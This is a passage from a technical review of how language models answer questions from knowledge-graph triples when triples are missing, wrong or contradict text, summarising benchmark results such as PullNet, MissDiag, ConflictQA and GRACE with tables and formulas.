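Canedo couldn't measure how much the strict prompt lowers the score when the right triples are present, because the direction of the difference depended on the scorer. The strict prompt asks for a line beginning "Answer:", which the scoring program looks for, while replies to the permissive prompt are mostly free prose. The strict prompt scored 0.045 lower than the permissive one when the scorer had a backup rule for reading prose, but 0.039 higher on the same replies without that rule. Both differences were statistically significant.

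The effect of hop count also can't be separated from that of the question set, because every question of one or two hops comes from LC-QuAD and every longer one comes from QALD. QALD's questions have more correct answers each (7.7 on average, against 3.1 for LC-QuAD), and the models recall more of them.

The study used no retriever and no passages, so it shows what a model does with a given set of triples, but not which triples a real search would miss or whether text would make up for the missing ones. It also tested only the two extremes, with the whole answer path present or absent. *Divide by Question, Conquer by Agent* (2025) tested some cases in between by removing progressively larger portions of the paths that support the answers, and its system's accuracy fell steadily.

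### Whether extra triples do harm

If irrelevant triples do no harm, a system should retrieve many, since a long list is more likely to include the one that matters. Canedo's other tests support this. On the 77 questions common to all prompt sizes, F1 was 0.752 with the answer path alone, 0.737 with 25 triples and 0.730 with 50, differences within the range of chance. Going from 50 to 200 triples raised F1 by 0.007. The order of the triples made no difference. Splitting a question into hops and showing the model only the right triples for each hop lowered F1 from 0.578 to 0.520.

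Earlier work suggests that stricter selection helps. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2023) picks the triples most similar to the question, and one of its baselines is a random sample of triples about the entities in the question. A random sample can easily leave out the triple with the answer, so if it does worse, the cause may be the missing triple rather than distraction by the others. Canedo's design separates these two causes by always keeping the answer path.

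Chen and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Canedo's. Their system lost 5 to 9 points of EM when it no longer selected relevant triples. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model than most of Canedo's, and small models are probably easier to distract. The kind of extra triple may matter too. In a question about a film prize, a fact about a South Korean university is easy to ignore, but (Roma, filmed in, Rome), which is true of Fellini's film, is not. For a strong model, including too many triples seems safer than risking losing the path, but this may not hold for a small one.

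### Deleting triples to see whether text fills the gap

Before large language models, researchers tested this by deleting facts from a graph. *Open Domain Question Answering Using Early Fusion of Knowledge Bases and Text* (Sun, Dhingra and colleagues, 2018) introduced GraftNet, a neural network that combines triples and sentences in a single graph. Each sentence links to the entities it mentions, so the network can follow a triple to an entity and then a link to a sentence that mentions it. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the network's top answer was right as the researchers kept more of the original facts.

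| Facts kept | WikiMovies, graph only | WikiMovies, graph and text | WebQSP, graph only | WebQSP, graph and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.2 | – | 25.3 |
| 10% | 19.7 | 75.4 | 15.5 | 31.5 |
| 30% | 48.4 | 82.6 | 34.9 | 40.7 |
| 50% | 67.7 | 87.6 | 47.7 | 49.9 |
| 100% | 97.0 | 96.9 | 66.7 | 67.8 |

On the film questions, adding text made up for much of the loss, and its benefit fell to zero as the graph became complete. On WebQSP, text added only 2 points when half the facts were missing from the graph.

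*PullNet* (Sun, Bedrax-Weiss and Cohen, 2019) extended the system to fetch triples and sentences in several rounds. They tested it with a random half of the triples deleted, including on MetaQA, a set of questions about films sorted by number of hops.

| Question set | Whole graph | Half the graph | Text only | Half the graph and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQA, one hop | 97.0 | 65.1 | 84.4 | 92.4 |
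| MetaQA, two hops | 99.9 | 52.1 | 81.0 | 90.4 |
| MetaQA, three hops | 91.4 | 59.7 | 78.2 | 85.2 |
| WebQSP | 68.1 | 50.3 | 24.8 | 51.9 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 47.2 | 31.5 | 13.1 | 33.7 |

If half the triples are gone, only one three-hop path in eight should survive, yet PullNet still answered about 60% of the three-hop questions. This is most likely because many questions have several right answers or several paths to one, and finding any one right answer is enough to score. PullNet's training also used paths from the complete graph, even for the tests on half of it, which probably raised the scores a little.

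Text fills gaps in an incomplete graph when it contains the missing facts, as Wikipedia does for films. On sets where text alone answers only 13–25% of the questions, it can't fill many gaps.

### Which missing triple matters most

These experiments deleted triples at random. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, compared four ways of deleting about 30% of the triples behind each question: at random, by the most common relation, next to the entity in the question, and close to the answer. They ran 13 systems on 1,050 questions. The table shows how many F1 points five of these systems lost (a minus sign means a gain).

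| System | F1 with all triples | Lost: random | Lost: next to the question's entity | Lost: close to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM, a network trained on graph questions | 46.7 | 3.0 | −24.1 | 12.1 |
| ToG, a model that walks the graph hop by hop | 79.5 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| GoG, which also writes missing triples itself | 81.7 | 12.1 | 2.3 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading the triples directly | 85.3 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 21.3 |
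| Qwen2.5-14B, reading the triples directly | 90.0 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 17.0 |

All 13 systems lost the most points, between 10.3 and 21.3, when the missing triples were close to the answer. Models that read triples directly lost an average of 26.7 points with the smallest sets of triples and 7.4 with the largest, which presumably contain other routes to the answer.

Deleting triples next to the question's entity often hurt performance only slightly, and sometimes improved it. Wang and colleagues suggest that those triples can distract a system, and something like this must be true for NSM, which gained 24 points. But the small losses have another possible explanation. The Golden Lion path has two triples, so a 30% cut rounds to one. Cutting close to the answer removes (Roma, filmed in, Mexico City), and the answer disappears from the prompt. Cutting next to the question's entity removes (2018 Golden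 Lion, awarded to, Roma), which also breaks the path but leaves "Mexico City" in the prompt. A model can then pick it because it is the only city there. A correct answer reached this way doesn't show that the model could do without the first hop.

### When the extractor leaves the gap

Deliberately deleting true triples leaves the remaining ones correct, whereas a weak extractor both misses true triples and adds false ones. Kelesis, Bougiatiotis and Paliouras (2026), in *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding*, studied this with CLUTRR, a set of short family stories in which the task is to work out how two people are related, using 2 to 10 hops. Three small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, extracted family relations from each story as triples and found about 71% of the true ones on average. A separate network, trained on graphs of family relations,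 then worked out the answer from the triples.

Given all the true triples, this network answered 60.7% of the questions correctly. With triples extracted by the largest of the three models, it answered 24.9%. At 71% recall, if triples went missing independently, about half of all two-hop paths and a quarter of four-hop paths would remain complete. Missing triples can't fully explain the drop, though, because accuracy was lowest on some of the shortest chains, at under 5% for most set-ups with two hops, and peaked at three or four. Invented or misread relations probably caused much of the drop.

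The extracted triples could also lower accuracy when a model read them directly. Gemma 3 4B answered 13.5% of the questions correctly from the story alone, but only 1.6% from the story plus its own triples. With the network's answer as a hint, the model scored 19.8%, still below the network's own 24.9%. Even complete and correct triples raised the models' scores by only 0.7 to 4.7 points over the story alone. Missing triples are only part of the problem for models this small, because the models can't reliably chain the triples they have.

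### Falling back on text

The natural remedy is to search for a passage that states the missing fact, as the cascades described earlier do automatically when the model judges its triples insufficient. This works only if such a passage exists. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, measured how often one does for WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions, whose answers come from Freebase, a large general graph that is no longer active. They deleted triples, let a system propose replacements, and looked for a passage to support each replacement that matched a deleted triple. They found no supporting passage for 76–96% of these correct replacements. Searching the whole text collection found real support for only another 4–14%.

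This fits PullNet's small gains from text on the same two sets. Part of the gap comes from Freebase's format, which represents many events with intermediate entities that no sentence would mention. Triples extracted from documents always have a source passage, so falling back on text should work better for them.

### Inferring the missing link

The model can also fill the gap itself. *Generate-on-Graph* (GoG, 2024) has the model write the missing triple from its weights and nearby triples. Its tests delete "critical" triples, the ones a question needs. *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025) explains that a 40% cut removes 40% of each question's critical triples, along with every other relation between the same pairs of entities. The cut is harsher than it sounds, and the percentages aren't comparable with PullNet's. After a 40% cut, ToG with GPT-3.5 scored lower than GPT-3.5 with no graph. GoG beat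 the other prompting methods by an average of 5 points on ComplexWebQuestions.

GoG did worse in later tests. MissDiag ran the three systems that explore a graph step by step on Qwen2.5-7B. GoG's score fell the most when triples near the answer were missing, and ended about 6 points below ToG's. Kang and colleagues found that only 3–14% of the triples GoG wrote matched a deleted one. The quality of GoG's guesses is limited by the model's memory, which was weak in the small models that both teams used.

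Links can also be missing because an extractor gave one thing several names. *Beyond Explicit Edges* (Gao and Metaxas, 2026) describes INSES, which infers these links while answering a question. At each step, a model picks useful triples around the current entities, and a program adds any entity whose name has an embedding very similar to that of a current entity's name. The inferred links last only for the current question, because a permanent link between "butterflies" and "female butterflies" could suggest that all butterflies lay eggs.

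Adding similar entities raised EM from 0.32 to 0.44 on MuSiQue, from 0.57 to 0.63 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 0.53 to 0.58 on HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, plain RAG with ten passages scored higher, at 0.67. INSES also improved on the original search methods of three kinds of extracted graph, by 4.7%, 9.1% and 27.5%. The 27.5% gain came on the largest graphs, which average 265 triples per article. The smallest graphs average only 13 triples per article, although each article comes with 15 test facts, and search cannot find a fact that the extractor did not record.

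Similar names can also cause errors. Gao and Metaxas illustrate the method with a question about Greenwood Laboratory School, which is in Springfield, Missouri, but the program links "Springfield" to "Springfield Illinois". This doesn't matter if the question only requires the country, but it would give the wrong state.

### Leaving the gap open

Kang and colleagues' system, TGComplete, adds a link only if text supports it. It scores each candidate as

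s = 0.35 · a + 0.65 · b

where a, between 0 and 1, grows with the number of articles that mention both entities in one passage, and b is the model's verdict on whether the text supports the link: 1 for yes, 0.6 for uncertain and 0 for no. The program accepts a link at s ≥ 0.5, unless it contradicts the graph. A "yes" always passes, since it gives at least 0.65, and a "no" always fails, since it gives at most 0.35. The count of articles matters only when the model is uncertain. If no candidate passes after two more searches, the program leaves the gap open.

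Of the links that TGComplete accepted, 15–21% matched a deleted triple, compared with 3–14% for GoG. Both rates are low, although a link can be true without matching a deleted triple. TGComplete's caution also excluded correct links, which made up 24–50% of its rejections. Yet its EM was not detectably different from GoG's, and 95–97% of the correct answers didn't depend on any unsupported link. The systems evidently had other ways to reach most of their correct answers, so this test provides little evidence about questions that depend on a single missing triple.

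Leaving a gap open is useful only if the model then says it can't answer. Canedo's strict prompt nearly achieves this with one sentence. When models were given another question's triples, their F1 under this prompt was 0.005, mostly because they declined to answer. Under the permissive prompt it was 0.231, a score that mixes answers from memory with errors. Like the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise, F1 and EM give no credit for refusals. But for a medical or legal question, a refusal would often be better than a guess.

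## When a triple is wrong or contradicts the text

A model can decline to answer if it detects that a triple is missing. But an instruction to refuse when facts are missing does not protect against a false triple, because the evidence looks complete.

### How a triple goes wrong

The table sorts false triples by cause. The examples about Karl Marx and Mary Shelley come from *Don't Worry About Quality* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a study of retrieval from flawed graphs.

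| Cause | Example | Usual origin |
|---|---|---|
| False memory | A model writes (Roma, filmed in, Rome) for Cuarón's film | Guessed |
| Misreading | A sentence about Marx's birth in Trier and his studies in Bonn becomes (Trier, related to, Bonn) | Extracted |
| Reversed relation | (Mary Shelley, child of, Percy Florence Shelley), though she was his mother | Extracted |
| Outdated fact | (Colorado, member of, Pac-12), which stopped being true in 2024 | Looked up, or guessed from old training data |
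| Swapped entity | A lookup for Cuarón's *Roma* returns (Roma, filmed in, Rome) from the entry for Fellini's | Looked up |

Each cause needs a different correction. Rereading the source sentence will reveal a misreading or a reversed relation, but not an outdated fact, since an old document may support it. A false memory and a swapped entity can produce the same triple, as in the first and last rows. A passage on Cuarón's filming locations would reveal both errors.

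Extraction can also put contradictory triples into one graph. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) attributes this to extracting triples one chunk at a time. Removing the 40% of triples with the rarest patterns changed accuracy from 64.85% to 65.28%. The gain may well be due to chance, but accuracy would more likely have fallen if most of those triples had been useful. Attackers can also plant false triples or passages, a risk that Zhao and colleagues mention among the causes of conflicting evidence.

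### A wrong search key and wrong evidence

The harm from a false triple depends on how the program uses it. A false triple used as a search key can still find the right passage, as in Sengupta and Wang's method, and the model can then discard the triple it guessed. If the program instead puts (Roma, filmed in, Rome) in the prompt as evidence, both the triple and any passage there can influence the answer. If there is no passage, the answer probably follows the triple. A false step in the model's written reasoning has much the same effect, unless a check against a knowledge base catches it.

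A wrong search key does more damage in a chain of searches. Suppose the question asks which river flows through the city where Marie Curie was born, and the system relies on (Marie Curie, born in, Paris). The next search is then about Paris. The passages it returns may all be accurate, but none mentions Warsaw, so the model answers "the Seine". A wrong key therefore does little harm only if the model reads a passage about the false fact before the next search.

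### Noise in a graph used as an index

Ma and colleagues tested triples in this role. Their system, CS-RAG, parses the question into open triples, looks for matching triples in a graph and then fetches the passages that those triples came from. The model that answers reads the passages and not the matched triples. To test the system, they took graphs that GPT-4o mini had extracted and altered each triple with a probability of 10% to 50%. They used three kinds of false triple:

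- a vaguer relation, as when "nominated for" becomes "associated with"
- a wrong entity, as when Marie Curie's birthplace changes from Warsaw to Paris
- a reversed relation, as when "mother of" becomes "child of"

F1 fell for the rival graph-based systems as noise increased, and fell faster when the noise was close to the entities in the question. CS-RAG's F1 stayed nearly level on all three multi-hop question sets.

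They also replaced the artificial noise with the real errors of a weak extractor. The table shows F1 with a graph from Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, before the arrow and with a graph from GPT-4o mini after it.

| System | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | 17.6 → 42.2 | 47.8 → 60.3 | 22.8 → 64.7 |
| GFM-RAG | 17.4 → 40.9 | 60.2 → 76.9 | 28.5 → 68.0 |
| NeuroPath | 22.8 → 43.5 | 60.0 → 73.2 | 34.2 → 64.9 |
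| CS-RAG | 41.9 → 45.1 | 68.8 → 71.0 | 66.4 → 69.8 |

HippoRAG 2 also answers from passages, but it lost up to 42 points with the weaker graph. Answering from passages is therefore not enough protection if a bad graph makes the system retrieve the wrong ones.

CS-RAG has a second route to the text. A ranking model scores the triples that match each hop, and a program turns the scores into shares p that add up to 1. It then calculates the effective number of candidates:

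N = 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …)

N is about 1.2 if two triples have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and 2 if both have 0.5. When N exceeds a threshold (1.5 for MuSiQue), the program skips the graph for that hop and searches the passages directly. With GPT-4o mini's graph, 45% of MuSiQue hops stayed within the threshold. With the weak graph, only 14% did, so the program mostly ignored the graph.

On MuSiQue and HotpotQA, the system did best when it used the graph least. On MuSiQue, F1 fell from 47.9 to 35.2 as a looser threshold raised the share of hops that relied on the graph from 26% to 81%, though the looser setting was faster and cheaper. The direct search also covers only the passages that the benchmark supplies with each question, so it would be less reliable on a large collection.

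### When triples and text disagree

Some systems put triples and passages into the prompt together, and the model has to choose if they disagree. Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark called ConflictQA to measure how well models choose. They took questions from WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions and made the conflicts as follows:

1. They collected true triples from the graph and introductory paragraphs from Wikipedia. GPT-4o added any necessary fact that a paragraph lacked.
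2. GPT-4o proposed plausible wrong answers, as many as there were right ones.
3. They put the wrong answers into the triples in place of the right ones.
4. GPT-4o wrote Wikipedia-style passages from the false triples.

The simpler setting has 802 one-hop questions, each answerable from either the text or the triples alone. The model receives true text with false triples, or true triples with false text, and the prompt includes a warning that the evidence may conflict.

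GPT-5.1, a model from 2025, had an F1 of 90.17 when both the text and the triples were true. False text lowered this to 68.45, and false triples lowered it to 46.74. All 12 models lost more F1 from false triples than from false text. The table gives F1 for six of them, and its last two columns show scores before and after the conflict in the harder setting.

| Model | One hop, all true | One hop, false triples | One hop, false text | Both sources needed, false triples | Both sources needed, false text |
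|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.0 | 21.9 | 76.2 | 53.3 → 26.3 | 89.0 → 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.7 | 46.8 | 63.1 | 57.8 → 42.1 | 83.0 → 47.5 |
| GPT-4o | 88.4 | 54.4 | 70.4 | 65.6 → 51.0 | 87.6 → 61.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.2 | 46.7 | 68.5 | 66.9 → 45.9 | 89.3 → 69.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 84.2 | 54.6 | 62.7 | 64.1 → 55.4 | 89.8 → 56.3 |
| o3-mini | 90.1 | 51.0 | 66.7 | 58.9 → 46.1 | 83.7 → 60.0 |

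A reply that lists both the right and the wrong answers gets partial credit on F1 but none on EM. GPT-5.1's EM was 32.05 with false triples and 51.88 with false text. If every reply gave only the right answers, only the wrong ones or both, then GPT-5.1 gave only the wrong answers on about 46% of questions and both on about 22% when the triples were false, compared with 23% and 25% when the text was false.

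Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely on triples because they are concise and explicit. The test's design may explain part of the effect. The true text is mostly a general introduction that mentions the relevant fact among many others, while the false text exists only to support the wrong answer. The truth is therefore harder to pick out when it appears in the text than when it appears in a triple, which states it as plainly as possible. The models also had no dates or publishers to judge by, only the evidence itself and their own memory.

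### When the answer needs both sources

The harder setting has 430 multi-hop questions that need both triples and text, as the Golden Lion question would if only the graph recorded the prize. Zhao and colleagues created conflicts by adding false triples or false passages while leaving the true evidence in place.

The preference for triples mostly disappears when the evidence is false. GPT-5.1 lost 21.0 points to false triples and 20.1 to false text. Eight of the 12 models lost more points to false text, including all three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Zhao and colleagues describe the general-purpose models as still more vulnerable to false triples, but only three of the nine lost more points to them. The amount of false evidence also differed, with the false passages increasing the text from about 50 tokens to about 510 and the false triples adding only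 two or three short lines.

The best order for the evidence varied by model. On one-hop questions with false triples, putting the true evidence first raised Qwen3-8B's F1 by 19.7 points but lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's by 7.7 and GPT-5.1's by 4.8. It hardly affected o3-mini's.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning made models rely more on the text. This raised EM for 11 of the 12 models when the triples were false. When the text was false, it helped GPT-5.1 and the reasoning models but made weaker models worse. For example, one question asks where the person who said "The sky is no longer the limit" died. Richard Nixon said it, and the true triple gives New York City, while a false passage gives Los Angeles. GPT-4o listed both cities when asked directly, but when asked to reason first it chose Los Angeles because the passage was more detailed.

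### Listing the candidates first

In Zhao and colleagues' remedy, XoT, the model first lists every answer that any of the evidence supports, with a short explanation for each, and doesn't judge them. It then compares the explanations and chooses an answer. The model is instructed not to mention which source an explanation came from, but GPT-4o did so anyway in the Nixon example, where it chose New York City.

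This table shows F1 on the one-hop questions before and after XoT.

| Model | False triples | False text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21.9 → 46.1 | 76.2 → 55.4 |
| Open-Mistral-7B | 29.7 → 36.9 | 67.1 → 48.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.9 → 59.4 | 62.7 → 63.5 |
| GPT-4o | 54.4 → 63.3 | 70.4 → 63.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 54.6 → 59.3 | 62.7 → 59.3 |
| o3-mini | 51.0 → 57.4 | 66.7 → 57.8 |

With XoT, every model scored higher when the triples were false, and five of the six scored lower when the text was false. The stronger models ended up with almost equal scores in the two cases. GPT-4o's average over both cases rose only from 62.4 to 63.5, and o3-mini's fell from 58.8 to 57.6. XoT seems to remove a preference for triples without making models much better at identifying which source is right.

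The gains were clearer when the answer needed both sources. F1 rose by 2 to 24 points with false triples. With false text, it rose by 2 to 6 points for four models and fell for the two smallest.

### Noticing the contradiction

A model can only weigh two claims against each other if it notices that they conflict. ConflictQA's prompt warns the model, but a deployed system's prompt may not. Lee, Lee and Kim (2025), in *MAGIC*, tested whether models notice conflicts in 1,080 pairs of passages. They took small groups of linked triples from Wikidata, had o3-mini write contradictory versions, and turned both into text. Some contradictions take several steps to see. For example, one passage places the town of Novo Jardim in the Brazilian state of Tocantins, while the other mentions that Tocantins borders Mato Grosso and that Mato Grosso contains Novo Jardim.

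Five models from 2023 and 2024 detected the contradiction in 64.5% of pairs on average and located it exactly in 40.5%. GPT-4o mini did best, at 83.6% and 55.0%. The reasoning model o1 scored 68.1% and 49.7%, partly because it tended to report no conflict in unclear cases. Lee and colleagues counted a contradiction as detected only if the model succeeded in all three attempts, which lowers the scores. Multi-hop contradictions were harder than direct ones. ConflictQA's conflicts are mostly direct, so it probably understates the difficulty of contradictions spread across several triples.

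### Models prefer text they wrote themselves

The conflicts so far involve evidence from outside the model, but guessed triples and background documents like those Vicuna wrote for KS-LLM come from a model. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tests what happens when a model-written passage conflicts with a retrieved one. It pairs questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA with one passage written by a model and one from Wikipedia, and keeps only the cases in which exactly one passage led the model to the right answer.

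| Model | Natural Questions, own passage right | Natural Questions, retrieved passage right | TriviaQA, own passage right | TriviaQA, retrieved passage right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 17.7 | 94.6 | 19.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9 | 14.9 | 94.1 | 18.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 90.2 | 18.6 | 92.1 | 20.3 |

The scores are exact match (EM). Each model could answer all of these questions from the right passage alone, so adding its own wrong passage caused the entire drop below 21%. Such cases are a minority, though. For GPT-4, those with the right answer in the retrieved passage made up 6% of Natural Questions.

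Models' preference for passages they wrote themselves isn't fully explained by those passages matching their memory. On Natural Questions cases where GPT-3.5's own passage, the retrieved passage and its direct answer all disagreed, it still followed its own passage 68% of the time and the retrieved one 13%. Models also preferred passages written by other models, though usually less strongly.

The team found two other causes more likely. A passage the model writes resembles the question more closely than a retrieved one, because the model writes it in response to the question. It is also complete, whereas retrieval systems cut articles into pieces of fixed length. When the team cut off the model's passages in the same way, the preference for them weakened but remained. Measured as (g − r)/(g + r), where g and r are the shares of answers that follow the model-written and the retrieved passage,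 GPT-3.5's preference fell from 0.75 to 0.48.

Guessed triples share both features, since a model writes them to fit the question and each is a complete statement. This makes it risky to put them in a prompt beside retrieved sentences, as KS-LLM does. But the experiment used passages, and its models were from 2023, so it is only indirect evidence about triples.

### Why no fixed rule of trust always works

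If models choose badly, a designer could choose for them by always trusting the triples or always trusting the model's memory. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that any such rule must fail somewhere. Their benchmark, GRACE, sets triples against memory and includes no passages. Canedo had swapped in another question's triples, which a model can recognise as irrelevant. GRACE changes only the triples on the answer path, and each question comes with four versions of its triples:

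- clean, with the original triples
- broken, with one triple on the answer path removed
- wrong, with the answer changed to a false one
- competing, with the true triples and the false copies together

A right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and a refusal 0. The final score is the average multiplied by 100, so a model that always answers and is right half the time scores 0.

Let π be the share of questions for which the triples are right, and suppose the rest have wrong triples. A method scores a on average with right triples and b with wrong ones. If it follows the same rule whatever π is, a and b don't change, and its overall score is

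S(π) = π · a + (1 − π) · b = b + (a − b) · π

This is a straight line in π. It starts at b, when all triples are wrong, and ends at a, when all are right.

Two of the methods tested with Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model, make the problem concrete. Astute RAG has the model write down what it knows and combine this with the evidence. It scored 40.1 on clean triples and −8.4 on wrong ones. USC samples several answers and has the model choose the most consistent. It scored 71.6 and −56.9. The lines are

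- Astute RAG: S = −8.4 + 48.5π
- USC: S = −56.9 + 128.5π

The two methods score the same, 21.0, when 48.5 = 80π, which puts π, the share of triples that are right, at about 0.61. If 90% of the triples are right, USC scores 58.8 and Astute RAG 35.3. If only 25% are right, USC scores −24.8 and Astute RAG 3.7. Someone who knew π could always get the higher of the two scores by using USC above 0.61 and Astute RAG below it. A method that ignores π can match the best possible score for some values of π, but it can do so for every value only if one rule is always best.

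None of the 13 methods tested did well on both clean and wrong triples. The argument depends on a method's average scores a and b staying the same as the mix changes. This holds in GRACE because the same questions appear in both versions, but in practice wrong triples may be concentrated on harder questions.

The right response to a false triple also depends on the purpose. *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiple-choice form of the benchmark that counts the false entity as correct, to test whether a system follows its evidence. RAPTOR, a system that retrieves from a tree of summaries, got 62.2% right with clean triples and 40.5% with swapped ones. The lower score is a fault if a company's graph is newer than the model's training data, but the same behaviour is a strength if the triple is wrong. The question alone can't settle whether to follow a triple either. A small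 model that decided from the question whether to fetch triples avoided 68% of the searches, but scored 9.7 points lower on the swapped versions than a system that always fetched them.

### Why the size of a disagreement doesn't settle it

A program could instead adapt to each question by measuring how far the triples change the model's prediction. AdaCAD, a method for choosing the next token, does this. It compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the evidence and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which is 0 when they are identical and grows as they differ. It uses the divergence α as a weight:

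score = log p(with evidence) + α · [log p(with evidence) − log p(from memory)]

The larger the disagreement, the harder AdaCAD pushes towards the evidence.

Suppose a model's memory gives "Mexico City" a probability of 0.9 and "Rome" 0.1, and a false triple reverses the two. The divergence is 0.37, and AdaCAD raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.90 to about 0.98. Now suppose the memory is wrong, giving "Rome" 0.9 and "Mexico City" 0.1, and a true triple reverses them. The divergence is still 0.37, because swapping the two sets of probabilities doesn't change it, so AdaCAD raises the correct answer, "Mexico City", by the same amount as it raised the wrong answer in the first case.

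Pham and Tran express the missing information with Bayes' rule. When the triples and the memory disagree,

odds that the triples are right = (how often triples beat memory in such conflicts) × (evidence about this particular conflict)

A number that is equally likely whichever side is right contributes a factor of 1. The symmetry alone doesn't prove that the divergence behaves this way, since models might disagree more sharply with evidence when they know the answer. To check, Pham and Tran measured the divergence with Llama 3.1 8B. Among questions with wrong triples, α averaged 0.345 when the model's memory was right and 0.343 when it was wrong. A more direct test would also include questions where the triples are right and the memory is wrong.

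AdaCAD's results do fit the argument. Llama knew the answer to 267 of the questions with wrong triples. It answered 20% of these incorrectly with an ordinary prompt and 70% with AdaCAD, and the added errors were mostly on questions it had refused to answer with the ordinary prompt. With clean triples, AdaCAD scored higher than any other method.

### Having the model state what it knows

Pham and Tran's own system supplies the two missing pieces of information, which are evidence about the model's memory and an estimate of how often the triples are right:

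1. The model reads the question and the triples, and writes up to eight triples of its own as notes. Each note confirms a given triple, contradicts one, adds a fact or links the question to an answer. It does this six times, and a note that recurs counts as better supported.
2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true. A program puts this into words, from "I am confident" to "I am not sure".
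3. The model reads the given triples and the notes together and reports two answers, one from the triples and one from its own knowledge.
4. A trained selector estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, and the user supplies π. The system answers only if the best candidate has a probability above one half, since a less likely answer would lose points on average.

Changing π shifts every answer that came from the triples. With logit(x) = log(x/(1 − x)), the new probability P′ satisfies

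logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit 0.25

where 0.25 is the share of right triples in the selector's training data. An answer with a probability of 0.5 at that share rises to 0.9 if the user sets π to 0.75. The selector leaves answers from the model's memory as they are.

The notes matter because a model that reads a false triple tends not to use what it knows. Given wrong triples, Qwen correctly answered only 8% of the questions it could answer unaided when the prompt was ordinary, and 67% with the notes. For Llama the figures were 12% and 32%. About 20–25% of Qwen's notes were false, but after calibration only 2–3% were both false and worded confidently.

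When one question in four had clean triples, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, while the best rival scored 29.4 and 27.5. With the true π, its lead over the best rival with Qwen was 25.8 points when a quarter of the triples were right, 21.3 when half were, and 1.5 when nearly all were. Pham and Tran developed the system on this data, so its lead is probably inflated. Some false triples were easy to spot because "George Washington" was the default wrong answer and appeared in 101 of the 675 wrong versions, but leaving those out made little difference to the overall score.

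The advantage disappeared when the model's own answers were usually wrong. On yes/no questions about housing law, where Qwen's answers from memory were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0 and an ordinary prompt 11.4. The system also transferred poorly to ClashEval, a test that uses altered documents instead of triples. Llama's selector gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right only 18% of the time. The system scored −29.1, which was 11 points better than an ordinary prompt but worse than the −9.5 of Yu and colleagues' method, in which the model answers from a document it writes itself. That method ignores the evidence, which helps when 89% of the documents are false.

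Users also have to know π. In the comparisons across different shares, the system received the true value, which the rival methods had no way to use. In practice, users could estimate π by checking a sample of triples by hand, but the sample would have to match the kind of question being asked, since a graph that is accurate on films may be out of date on sports leagues.
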